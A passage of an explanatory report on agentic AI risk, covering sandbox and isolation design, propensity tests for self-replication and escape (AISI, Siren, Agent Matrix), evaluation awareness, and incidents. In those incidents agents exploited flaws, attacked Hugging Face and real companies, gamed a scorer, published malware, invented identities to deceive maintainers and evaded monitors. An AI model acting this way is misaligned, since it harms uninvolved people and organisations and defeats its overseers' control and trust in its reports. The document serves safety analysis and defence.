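| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 min 35 s |
| All five tasks in the comparison | not completed | 264 minutes | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The people had struggled to choose among several ways of reading the robot's sensors. Opus quickly picked one that worked, and much of its code ran correctly the first time. But it chose an outdated method for recognising objects, which is probably why one of its attempts to detect the ball took much longer than the others.

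The comparison with people makes the model look somewhat better than it should, because there was only one team of each kind, both were new to robots, and people have to read, discuss and type. An experienced robotics engineer would presumably have needed far less than three hours. The comparison between the two models is more informative. Claude could not connect to the robot at first, but less than a year later it did so within minutes, although Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics skills.

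Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. The human teams' programs had also failed at this. People with a handheld controller and some practice could nudge the ball back, because they saw it drifting off course and corrected the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that made the robot fetch the ball autonomously, so the robot was capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely write such a program with more time and a better harness.

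The tasks also left out some of the hardest parts of robotics. Opus sent commands to a finished product and didn't have to develop its own method for controlling the robot's motors. The result therefore applies best to machines that already come with working control software. These include many consumer products, such as drones and robot vacuum cleaners.

An agent that is bad at fetching could still hurt someone. In the first round, a runaway robot dog almost rammed one of the human teams. In the second, a person approved the model's commands, so the test doesn't show how often an unsupervised agent would cause such an accident.

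Slow hardware wouldn't necessarily make such an agent safer. The fifteen TV boxes would take more than seven hours to write a program as long as Opus 4.7's, assuming about ten tokens per line, but the program would then run at the full speed of the robot's own computer.

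## What a sandbox restricts and what it leaves open

An agent can only damage what its commands can reach, whatever hardware its model runs on. System administrators limited what untrusted programs could reach long before language models existed, and sandboxes for agents use the same methods.

OpenAI's Codex combines an approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask, with a sandbox, which limits what a command can touch once it runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. With fewer prompts, users might read the ones that remain, but the figure doesn't show how many accidents sandboxing prevented.

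### From a restricted account to a machine with no network

The simplest form of isolation is a user account that only the agent uses, without root access. It protects the system and other people's files without slowing the agent down, provided the owner has set the file permissions correctly. But the agent can still read, change or delete anything in its own account, including OpenClaw's saved logins.

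Some harnesses go further and restrict each shell command to certain folders and websites. Claude Code has such a sandbox, but Anthropic says it covers only shell commands. The tools that edit files and any add-on programs the owner has connected run outside it, so Anthropic considers the sandbox insufficient on its own for an agent working unattended.

A container puts a program, and everything that program starts, in a compartment with its own files and network connection. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to memory, files and hardware. Sharing a kernel keeps containers fast and light, which suits a small board, but a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. MITRE's *MID-015*, a page of security advice for makers of embedded devices, explains that a kernel usually gives attackers more to target than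 the software that separates virtual machines. Specialists therefore generally consider containers a weaker form of isolation than virtual machines.

A container also protects only what the owner keeps out of it. If the owner shares the photograph folder with the container and gives the agent write access, the agent can delete the photographs without escaping the container.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether models can get out of containers. The first models tested often escaped containers with known misconfigurations but failed the hardest cases. Claude Mythos Preview, announced soon afterwards, solved every case at least once. The researchers had planted the weaknesses and nobody was monitoring the containers, so these results don't show how often an agent would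 escape a well-maintained one.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones. Startup time and memory use used to be strong arguments against virtual machines, but Anthropic's deployment guide mentions a lightweight kind that starts in under an eighth of a second and adds less than 5 MB of memory. The software inside still needs its own memory, which could be a problem on a 4 GB board. The guide also warns that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than every alternative, because their security depends on the hypervisor and on the code that imitates hardware. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose advice Marchand and colleagues summarise, recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it.

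A separate physical machine shares no kernel, memory or disk with the owner's main computer, so a flaw in the second machine's software doesn't directly expose the main computer. The owner has to pay for the second machine and keep it updated. The separation fails if the second machine holds a login for the main computer, or if the main computer trusts every device on the home network.

Disconnecting the machine from every network prevents the agent from emailing anyone, spending money or attacking a computer elsewhere. It also cuts off any remote model, so the owner needs hardware that can run a local one. Someone has to move updates and results by hand, usually on a USB stick, which can carry malware. The agent can still delete every file on the machine or leave an attached pump running.

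### Open connections and working passwords

Most owners won't disconnect the agent, because it needs the network for its work. Anthropic argues that restricting only files or only the network is not enough. An agent confined to one folder could still send that folder's contents anywhere over an open connection, and an agent with free access to the disk could change the files that enforce a network restriction.

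A sandbox's restrictions matter even if the model has no bad tendencies, because someone else may be giving it instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. If the agent follows an instruction to send private files to a stranger's server, a network rule can still block the transfer.

OpenAI's Codex has no network access by default. When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Such a list blocks most places an agent could send data, but the agent can still send data through any permitted site. Even if the list contains only an email service, the agent can email data to anyone. Anthropic warns that a filter that doesn't decrypt traffic can't fully verify where the traffic is going.

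The sandbox's list of allowed network destinations must also include the model's provider, unless the model runs locally. Anthropic states that isolation doesn't change what the harness sends to the provider, which includes the files the agent reads.

Passwords create a different problem, because a service will accept a valid login from a locked-down virtual machine just as it would from the owner's laptop. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) recounts a case, reported by ABC News in Australia, in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal. Restricting access to the user's files would not have prevented any of the damage, which was all in the gym's system.

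Developers can keep the password away from the agent. Anthropic recommends a design in which the agent sends its request without a password to a proxy, a small program outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the request, adds the password and passes it on. The online version of Claude Code handles code uploads this way, and its proxy can refuse an upload to any part of a project other than the one the user chose. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes another precaution for agents working on rented machines. Each job gets a new login that expires after ten minutes, so a stolen copy soon becomes useless.

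A proxy is better at preventing a password from being stolen than from being misused. If the proxy in the gym case had checked only that requests went to the booking site, the other customer would still have lost their place. To prevent that, the proxy would have had to allow new bookings but refuse changes to anyone else's. Somebody has to write such rules for every service, and many services don't offer permissions that narrow.

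*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it approves payments and alters contracts. The logs look normal because every action came from an agent the company trusted. The attack works because the agent has excessive permissions, and it requires no software flaw in the payment system.

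### A root agent on a board at home

Suppose an agent on a Raspberry Pi in a kitchen waters the plants with a small pump, switches the lights, photographs parcels at the front door and sorts the owner's photos into albums. The model runs remotely, and the owner has given the agent root access so that it can install any software it needs.

This already goes against advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. After the gym incident, the Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice and recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions. OpenClaw's sandbox is off unless the owner turns it on. Its standard container has no network access, a read-only system and no root access, which would prevent much of what follows but would also stop the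 agent from installing software on the board.

The agent has root access to the board, so the owner has to set limits elsewhere, such as at the router, on the provider's billing page or at the wall socket.

The owner starts with an empty memory card and puts on it only the files the agent's jobs require. The original photographs stay on the main computer, and the agent sorts copies. It can't destroy the only copy of a photograph or read tax records, because neither the originals nor the records are on the card. It can still ruin its own system, and it can leak the copies or the pictures from the front door. Making the copies read-only on the board wouldn't add much protection, since root could make them writable again.

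**Accounts.** The agent gets its own email address. With access to the owner's account, it could read years of private messages and reset the passwords of other services, most of which email reset links. The agent can still send embarrassing or fraudulent messages from its own address. The owner also has to decide who can message the agent. OpenClaw warns that everyone who can do so shares its powers, and describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". For example, a houseguest with the agent's number could turn off the lights or ask for the door pictures.

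**Network.** The owner sets the router to keep the board on a guest network, away from the household's computers, and to let it contact only a list of approved outside services. The agent then can't search the main computer for weaknesses or join an attack on a stranger's website. The lights are on the household network, so the owner has to make an exception for their controller. The agent also can't scan the household network for unfamiliar devices, a job Raspberry Pi suggests for its boards. It can still leak data through the approved services. The router's password mustn't be anywhere on the board, because the agent could use it to change these rules.

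**Attached devices.** The operating system can allow or refuse the use of the pump, but it can't distinguish three seconds of watering from three hours. A physical limit works better. A pump that draws from a five-litre tank instead of the water main can spill at most five litres, though the plants can still drown or dry out. The owner can aim the camera so that it shows the doorstep but not the neighbours' windows, although the agent could still photograph every visitor.

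An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill, because the harness sends the whole transcript back to the model after every command. If each command and its result add 500 tokens, a job of 100 commands sends about 2.5 million tokens in total, and a job of 1,000 commands sends about 250 million. Ten times as many commands can therefore cost a hundred times as much, though the difference is smaller if the harness summarises the transcript or the provider discounts repeated text. Prepaid credit without automatic top-up caps the loss, but the agent may then stop halfway through a job when the money runs out, so hardware such as a pump shouldn't depend on the model to switch it off. An agent that is allowed to buy things also needs a prepaid card, because a limit on model use doesn't cover purchases.

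The main computer backs up the board's files every night, using a login that the board doesn't hold. A drive left plugged into the board would be a poor backup, because anyone with root access to the board could erase it. The main computer also has to keep older versions long enough for the owner to notice a loss. If it keeps two weeks of them and the owner notices after a month that the agent has emptied an album, the backup contains only the empty album. A good backup limits most losses to a day's changes, but it can't undo a leaked picture, a sent email or somebody's removal from a waiting list.

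**Power.** Someone in the house should know which plug to pull. Even with root, the agent can't run a command that prevents someone from pulling it. A smart plug is less reliable if the agent can reach it over the network, as it can reach the lights. The pump should be one that stops when the board loses power. Unplugging the board doesn't stop anything the agent has started on other machines, as the photo booth agent did on a second board, so the owner also has to cancel the agent's logins from another device. An agent with root can set a program to start with the board, so the owner should replace the contents of the memory card before plugging the board back in.

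Even with these restrictions, the agent can still lose a day's work sorting photographs, leak copies of them and kill some plants. Most households could probably tolerate losing the work and the plants. The leak is more serious, and the surest way to prevent it is to sort the photographs without the agent.

### Isolation makes tests safer and less realistic

The same problem is harder for a laboratory testing a dangerous capability, because it tells the agent to do as much harm as it can. Tests of full ability often run without the usual safeguards, as AISI's Zero Energy test did. The agent under test can therefore be more dangerous than the product customers get, and needs stronger isolation. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face.

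Marchand and colleagues put each container in their test inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container was still inside the virtual machine, which had no known weakness it could use to get out. This setup works well for testing whether an agent can get through a particular barrier. It works less well for testing replication, because the agent has to deal with sellers, banks and strangers outside the virtual machine.

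Testers then have to simulate the outside world, and the simulation can be easier or harder than reality. AISI's simulated cloud provider, for example, was easier to deal with than a real one because it had no fraud department. Marchand and colleagues gave their agents no web search and acknowledge that having it might have improved the results, so some agents may have failed only because they couldn't look up a manual.

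Some setups fall between a sealed machine and the open internet. Under OpenAI's network policy, Codex reads web pages from a copy stored by the company. The same method would let an agent in a test read a manual without contacting a live site, although it couldn't open an account or rent a server that way. A human supervisor can also intercept risky actions, as in the 2023 tests, but that becomes impractical when an agent issues hundreds of commands in an hour.

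The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend repeating evaluations with different tools and levels of access, then widening an agent's access in stages once people use it for real work. This is sensible, because developers can catch a model that causes trouble in a sealed machine before they give it internet access. But the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during a test, and a model's awareness that it is being evaluated makes its good behaviour at one stage weaker evidence about the next. This is a bigger problem for propensity evaluations than for capability evaluations, in which testers tell the model to attempt the task.

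## Tests of what a model does unasked

GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run, but AISI had told it to. The result says nothing about how often Astra would attack a network while doing some other job, because the testers had already made that choice for it. For an agent doing ordinary work, the chance that a task ends in harm is roughly:

chance of harm = P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given an opportunity) × P(success, given an attempt)

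A capability evaluation estimates how likely a model is to succeed at a harmful action if it tries, and a propensity evaluation estimates how likely it is to try. How often it has the opportunity depends on what people use it for. Suppose an opportunity arises in one task in 10,000, and the model takes it 1% of the time and always succeeds. One task in a million then ends in harm. A household would probably never see this happen, but a company whose agents handle a million tasks a day would see it about once a day.

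Refusals in replication tests show how a model responds to an order, so they don't supply the missing number for what it does without one.

### An ordinary task with a harmful shortcut

In a propensity evaluation, testers give the model an ordinary task and put a harmful shortcut within its reach, without telling it to take the shortcut. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes such a test for self-replication. The testers never tell the agent to copy itself, so it has to notice a problem, such as a heavy load on its service, and decide on its own that a copy would help. The researchers used only tasks the agent could complete, so that an impossible goal wouldn't distort the result.

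The shortcut should also be easy to take, or a model could score low because it can't take the shortcut rather than because it tends not to. Counting only completed harm causes the same confusion. A model that tries in half of its runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts causes harm in 5% of runs. So does a model that tries in 5% of runs and always succeeds, although it tries only a tenth as often.

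Small changes to a scenario can change what a model does. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measured the effects of twelve factors across several test environments and found that conflicts and threats made unsanctioned behaviour more common. The researchers also guarded against regression to the mean, which can easily mislead such studies. If someone tries fifty scenarios, picks the one in which the model behaved worst, removes a threat from it and runs it again, the model will probably behave better even if the threat made no difference, because the first result was partly due to chance.

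### Copying under pressure

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 models would copy themselves without being told to. Each agent ran as a service on a group of machines managed by Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts and stops copies of services. The agent had a shell, manuals and old logs. Each model had ten trials in each of two scenarios.

In the heavy-load scenario, requests piled up and the agent had to get its service back to a "healthy" state, which it could do by starting more copies of itself. In the termination scenario, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service to free up resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Adding copies to the same group helped only briefly. The lasting solution was to set up a separate group that the process wasn't shrinking, which Zhang and colleagues call an escape.

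They recorded whether the agent made any copies, whether it made more than the task needed, and how many it made over the ten trials. They combined these into a risk score from 0 to 1:

risk score = R × (0.5 × O + 0.5 × C)

R is the share of trials with at least one copy, O is the share with too many, and C is the total number of copies converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Heavy load: trials with too many copies | Heavy load: total copies | Termination: trials with too many copies | Termination: total copies |
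|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 20 | 70% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 20 | 90% | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 20 | 80% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38 | 60% | 21 |
| o4-mini | 60% | 32 | 30% | 18 |

The study's best-known finding is that over half of the models showed a marked tendency towards uncontrolled replication, meaning that they copied too much. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* shortens this to over half of the models attempting to replicate. That is a different claim, because every model in the main results made copies in at least 70% of its trials under heavy load.

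A human administrator would normally start more copies of an overloaded service. Both Claude models averaged two new copies per trial and fixed the problem every time, so two were evidently enough. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B averaged between six and seven, which wastes computing power but is far from escaping human control. As in Palisade's tests, the Claude and GPT agents did not have their own weights to copy.

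The termination scenario is closer to what people worry about. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had never made too many copies under heavy load, set up a separate group in seven of ten trials. But the instructions described keeping the service available as its "primary mission", and the researchers counted the escape as completing the task. The model would have typed the same commands whether it was trying to save itself or the service.

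Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the heavy-load scenario that explicitly prohibited the agents from consuming any of the cluster's resources, which better tests whether the models respect limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying altogether, and o4-mini went from copying in 90% of trials to 20%. Qwen3-32B, with its written reasoning turned off, still copied in 90%. The paper's text describes the Claude models in general as perfectly compliant, but its table shows Claude Sonnet 4 copying in every trial despite the ban.

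Two of the paper's other conclusions are also shaky. When the researchers added a threat of shutdown to the ban, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. They take this as evidence that survival pressure can override a restriction, but one extra trial in ten could easily be chance. They also conclude that written reasoning makes models less reckless. In the termination scenario, they give Qwen3-32B a risk score of 0.85 without reasoning and 0.70 with it. But without reasoning, the model made too many copies in only 40% of trials, so their formula can't give it a score above 0.70. The two scores appear to be swapped, which would mean that reasoning made this model riskier.

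All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### An attack nobody asked for

AISI published a more serious result on 28 September 2026. It had given OpenAI's models a security test with a limited scope inside a simulation and recorded whether they attacked anything outside that scope. In a supply chain attack, someone slips malicious code into software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews.

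AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so these figures overstate the risk customers would face. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model had also received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack, which may have encouraged it to look for another way.

Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of Astra's attacks, but many people run agents so that they don't have to answer such questions. When AISI repeated the test with stricter instructions that put everything except a list of local systems off limits, Astra still occasionally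 completed an attack.

The gap between 29.2% and 6.3% probably reflects differences in both willingness and skill, since both figures count completed attacks and Sol is a weaker hacker. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

OpenAI's own testing ranked the models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI figures showing that Sol went beyond an authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

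Astra may have learned to respect the kind of boundary in OpenAI's test but not the kind in AISI's. Also, a model that never misbehaves in 100 independent runs could still have a true misbehavior rate as high as about 3%. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

The drop in flags is harder to interpret because OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If the flagging relied partly on that reasoning, part of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

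### Siren

Anthropic's Siren, published on 24 November 2026, better separates willingness from skill. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), each model gets a routine system administration task in a sandbox with a deliberate, easy-to-find weakness. Something useful for the task is outside the sandbox. The instructions may stress urgency or thoroughness but never give permission to leave, and some tasks cannot be finished without leaving. A second sandbox with no outside connection surrounds the first.

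Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox or tried to reach something there 21% to 32% of the time. In 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they misused what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. The misuse rates for two older models were 12.7% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5. iXBT's *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) presents the misuse figures as the rate of escape attempts, which makes the recent models look much better contained than they were.

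Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case of misuse, in which the agent found a login outside the sandbox and used it after concluding that its task allowed this. That looks more like the assistant that took another customer's place at the gym than like an agent trying to escape. Such misuse could still do a lot of damage if the login belonged to a bank or a hospital.

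The models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic described it to them and gave them six rules, including one to stop and report any missing access. With these instructions, the recent models left it in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in almost a quarter.

Anthropic warns that these rates don't estimate how often models do this in real use. Every Siren scenario contains a weakness and something tempting beyond it, while most real tasks presumably have neither. Anthropic also ran the tests without the safeguards in its products.

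### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can bias a propensity test in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, so the test underestimates the danger. It may also decide that a simulated target can't be hurt and attack something it would otherwise leave alone. Punto Informatico reports that Astra sometimes justified its attacks by reasoning that they weren't dangerous or weren't forbidden. AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results.

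Researchers usually check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. In Siren, the four recent models mentioned a possible test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The recent models also behaved better, and Anthropic can't tell whether suspicion made them cautious or whether training made them both suspicious and cautious.

The suspicions that the models wrote down probably can't explain most of the improvement. The least favourable figures for the recent models are a misuse rate of 1.6% and suspicion in 67% of scenarios. Even if every case of misuse came from the other 33%, the rate there would be 4.8% (1.6 / 0.33), far below the 25.8% for Mythos 5. This assumes that the scenarios that aroused no suspicion were about as tempting as the rest. It also assumes that the models wrote down any suspicions they had, which nobody can confirm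 from the reasoning alone.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" only for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A model that notes "this may be a test" and carries on as before has not spoiled the measurement.

An agent with a shell can also investigate its surroundings, which a chatbot without one can't. In April 2026, AISI described putting an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

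Making tests more realistic only partly stops models from recognising them. To study whether Claude models would sabotage safety research, AISI built a tool that imitates the conditions of real use. When AISI ran real tasks through the tool, models couldn't reliably tell these versions from the originals. But they could still recognise some of the scenarios AISI had generated to test safety, perhaps because a convenient chance to misbehave suggests a test. AISI found no sabotage, which is less reassuring because models could tell that some scenarios were tests.

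### Artificial temptation or early warning

A sceptic can argue that these tests mostly measure how good researchers are at building traps, because the designers put a weakness in every sandbox, write instructions that push the model towards it, and remove the safeguards. Oscar O'Rahilly, one of Siren's two named researchers, gave this view some support. According to iXBT, he said that in other Anthropic experiments Claude sometimes kept to its limits better when it thought a situation was real. After Claude models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic called their behaviour misaligned but unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Both points may be right, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in them being true.

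The argument for treating the tests as an early warning is that they make a vague threat specific. Anthropic argues that once researchers have seen an agent alter records or hide a change to a program, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. Models also misbehave in tests that weren't designed to tempt them. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

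AISI's simulation is a weaker example of an *early* warning, because AISI drew on earlier incidents to build it, and by then agents had acted against real people and organisations. The simulation showed that a newer model would repeat a known kind of failure, which is useful to know before a release. AISI acknowledges that testers also need to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an urgent and unsolved problem.

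Researchers could help settle the dispute by making the same scenario steadily more realistic. It would favour the sceptic if harmful actions became rarer as fewer models suspected a test, and strengthen the early-warning reading if they stayed as common or increased. Researchers could also state the rules clearly, because a model that stops when told the limits may only have misunderstood its task. Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for Astra's occasional attacks under AISI's stricter instructions and for Mythos 5's behaviour after Anthropic gave it the six rules.

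A more direct check would compare the tests with records of real use. AISI's simulation suggests that Astra oversteps its limits more often than Sol, while OpenAI's test suggests the reverse. If OpenAI published how often each model overstepped its limits in comparable work, with the same access and monitoring, outsiders could see which test had predicted the result. If neither had, the sceptic would have the stronger case.

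## What happened when agents had real access

Agents have done real damage in ordinary use and during tests in which they could reach the real internet. Most of the well-documented cases come from tests, because developers keep full transcripts of them. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each searched their transcripts and published what they found.

### A desktop that no longer started

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, asked an agent to connect his laptop to his desktop computer. The agent was Claude running in a harness of a few hundred lines that he had written himself. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* reproduces The Register's account of the incident. The agent didn't know the desktop's network address, so it searched the network, found the machine and logged in.

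Shlegeris expected the agent to stop there. Instead, it examined the system and began updating the software, including the kernel. It then edited the settings of the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. After the next restart, the desktop wouldn't boot.

The agent used access it already had. The laptop held a key that opened the desktop without a password, and the account on the desktop could run commands as root. Shlegeris saw what was happening and let it continue because it amused him. One reader pointed out that the agent's instructions told it not to ask before installing software, and to carry on without help whenever it could. When the agent logged in, the desktop displayed a notice that 227 updates were available, which looked like a job to do, and the agent had no instruction about when to stop.

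### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't allow the kind of attack they required. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

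The sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and some agents found they could use it to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what happened next, on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

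Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. The agents had also read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Most of the agents that joined the attack wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports, such as Fortune's in July (2026), had said the agents were looking for the answers to their tasks. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted the ones they already had, and the attack gained them nothing.

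The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the shared service. One agent then found 14 Hugging Face logins that users had exposed publicly, and others exploited more unknown flaws to get inside the company's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 servers, gained root access on at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories.

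The message board made the agents far more dangerous than the same number working alone. If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%. With a message board, all the others can then use it too. This is roughly what happened at Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, one agent devised a way to extract files from the company's servers, and hundreds of others were using it within hours.

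One agent called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and left. Another paused because it thought the task didn't permit harm to real infrastructure, but resumed after a different agent posted "GO" on the board. It described this message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give any.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around their task, and the training rewarded them for it. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

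Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the failure to act on earlier signs as a main finding of OpenAI's own report. On 12 May, an agent left the first note asking others for help, and later that month an internal team saw both the messages and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't have to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. The company resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

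Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An OpenAI alert on 19 July started the investigation that found the connection. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some logins and Hugging Face replied that it already had (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

### Three break-ins at Anthropic, then a fourth

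OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each test, the instructions gave the model a fictional target and a flag to find, and stated that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests, the machines were in fact online, and the models could reach the internet without getting past any barrier.

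Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, which shared a name with a real company's website. In four runs, it instead attacked the real company, which had nothing to do with the test, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model recognised at some point that the company was real, but that didn't make it stop.

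Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public registry most people use to install Python software. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new uploads for malware. Mythos 5 collected login details from that system and used them to get into the company's database.

The model had taken a long time to get a PyPI account. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. It tried several ways to pay, including searching for cryptocurrency, but all of them failed. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked.

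The third model, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application using well-known methods. It then worked out that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic at first took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. But when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

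Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had written repeatedly that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on those statements. In one experiment, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies that saw the same outputs without the preceding transcript were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

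The second explanation is better supported, because it rests on experiments and not only on what the model wrote. It also gives more reason to doubt that reading a model's reasoning will catch such behaviour. OpenAI believes its current monitoring, which reads this reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But when Anthropic tested new monitors of the same general kind on its own incidents, they missed Mythos 5's attack because the monitor also treated as true the model's written insistence that everything was simulated.

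The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to be online. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

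### Ten runs out of 122

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks, again with the developers' usual safeguards off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the change. Agents also sent malicious files to real people, and one left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later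 agents found these notes and used the accounts that agent had left behind.

AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July that one of the test machines was sending data through an anonymity network. They shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

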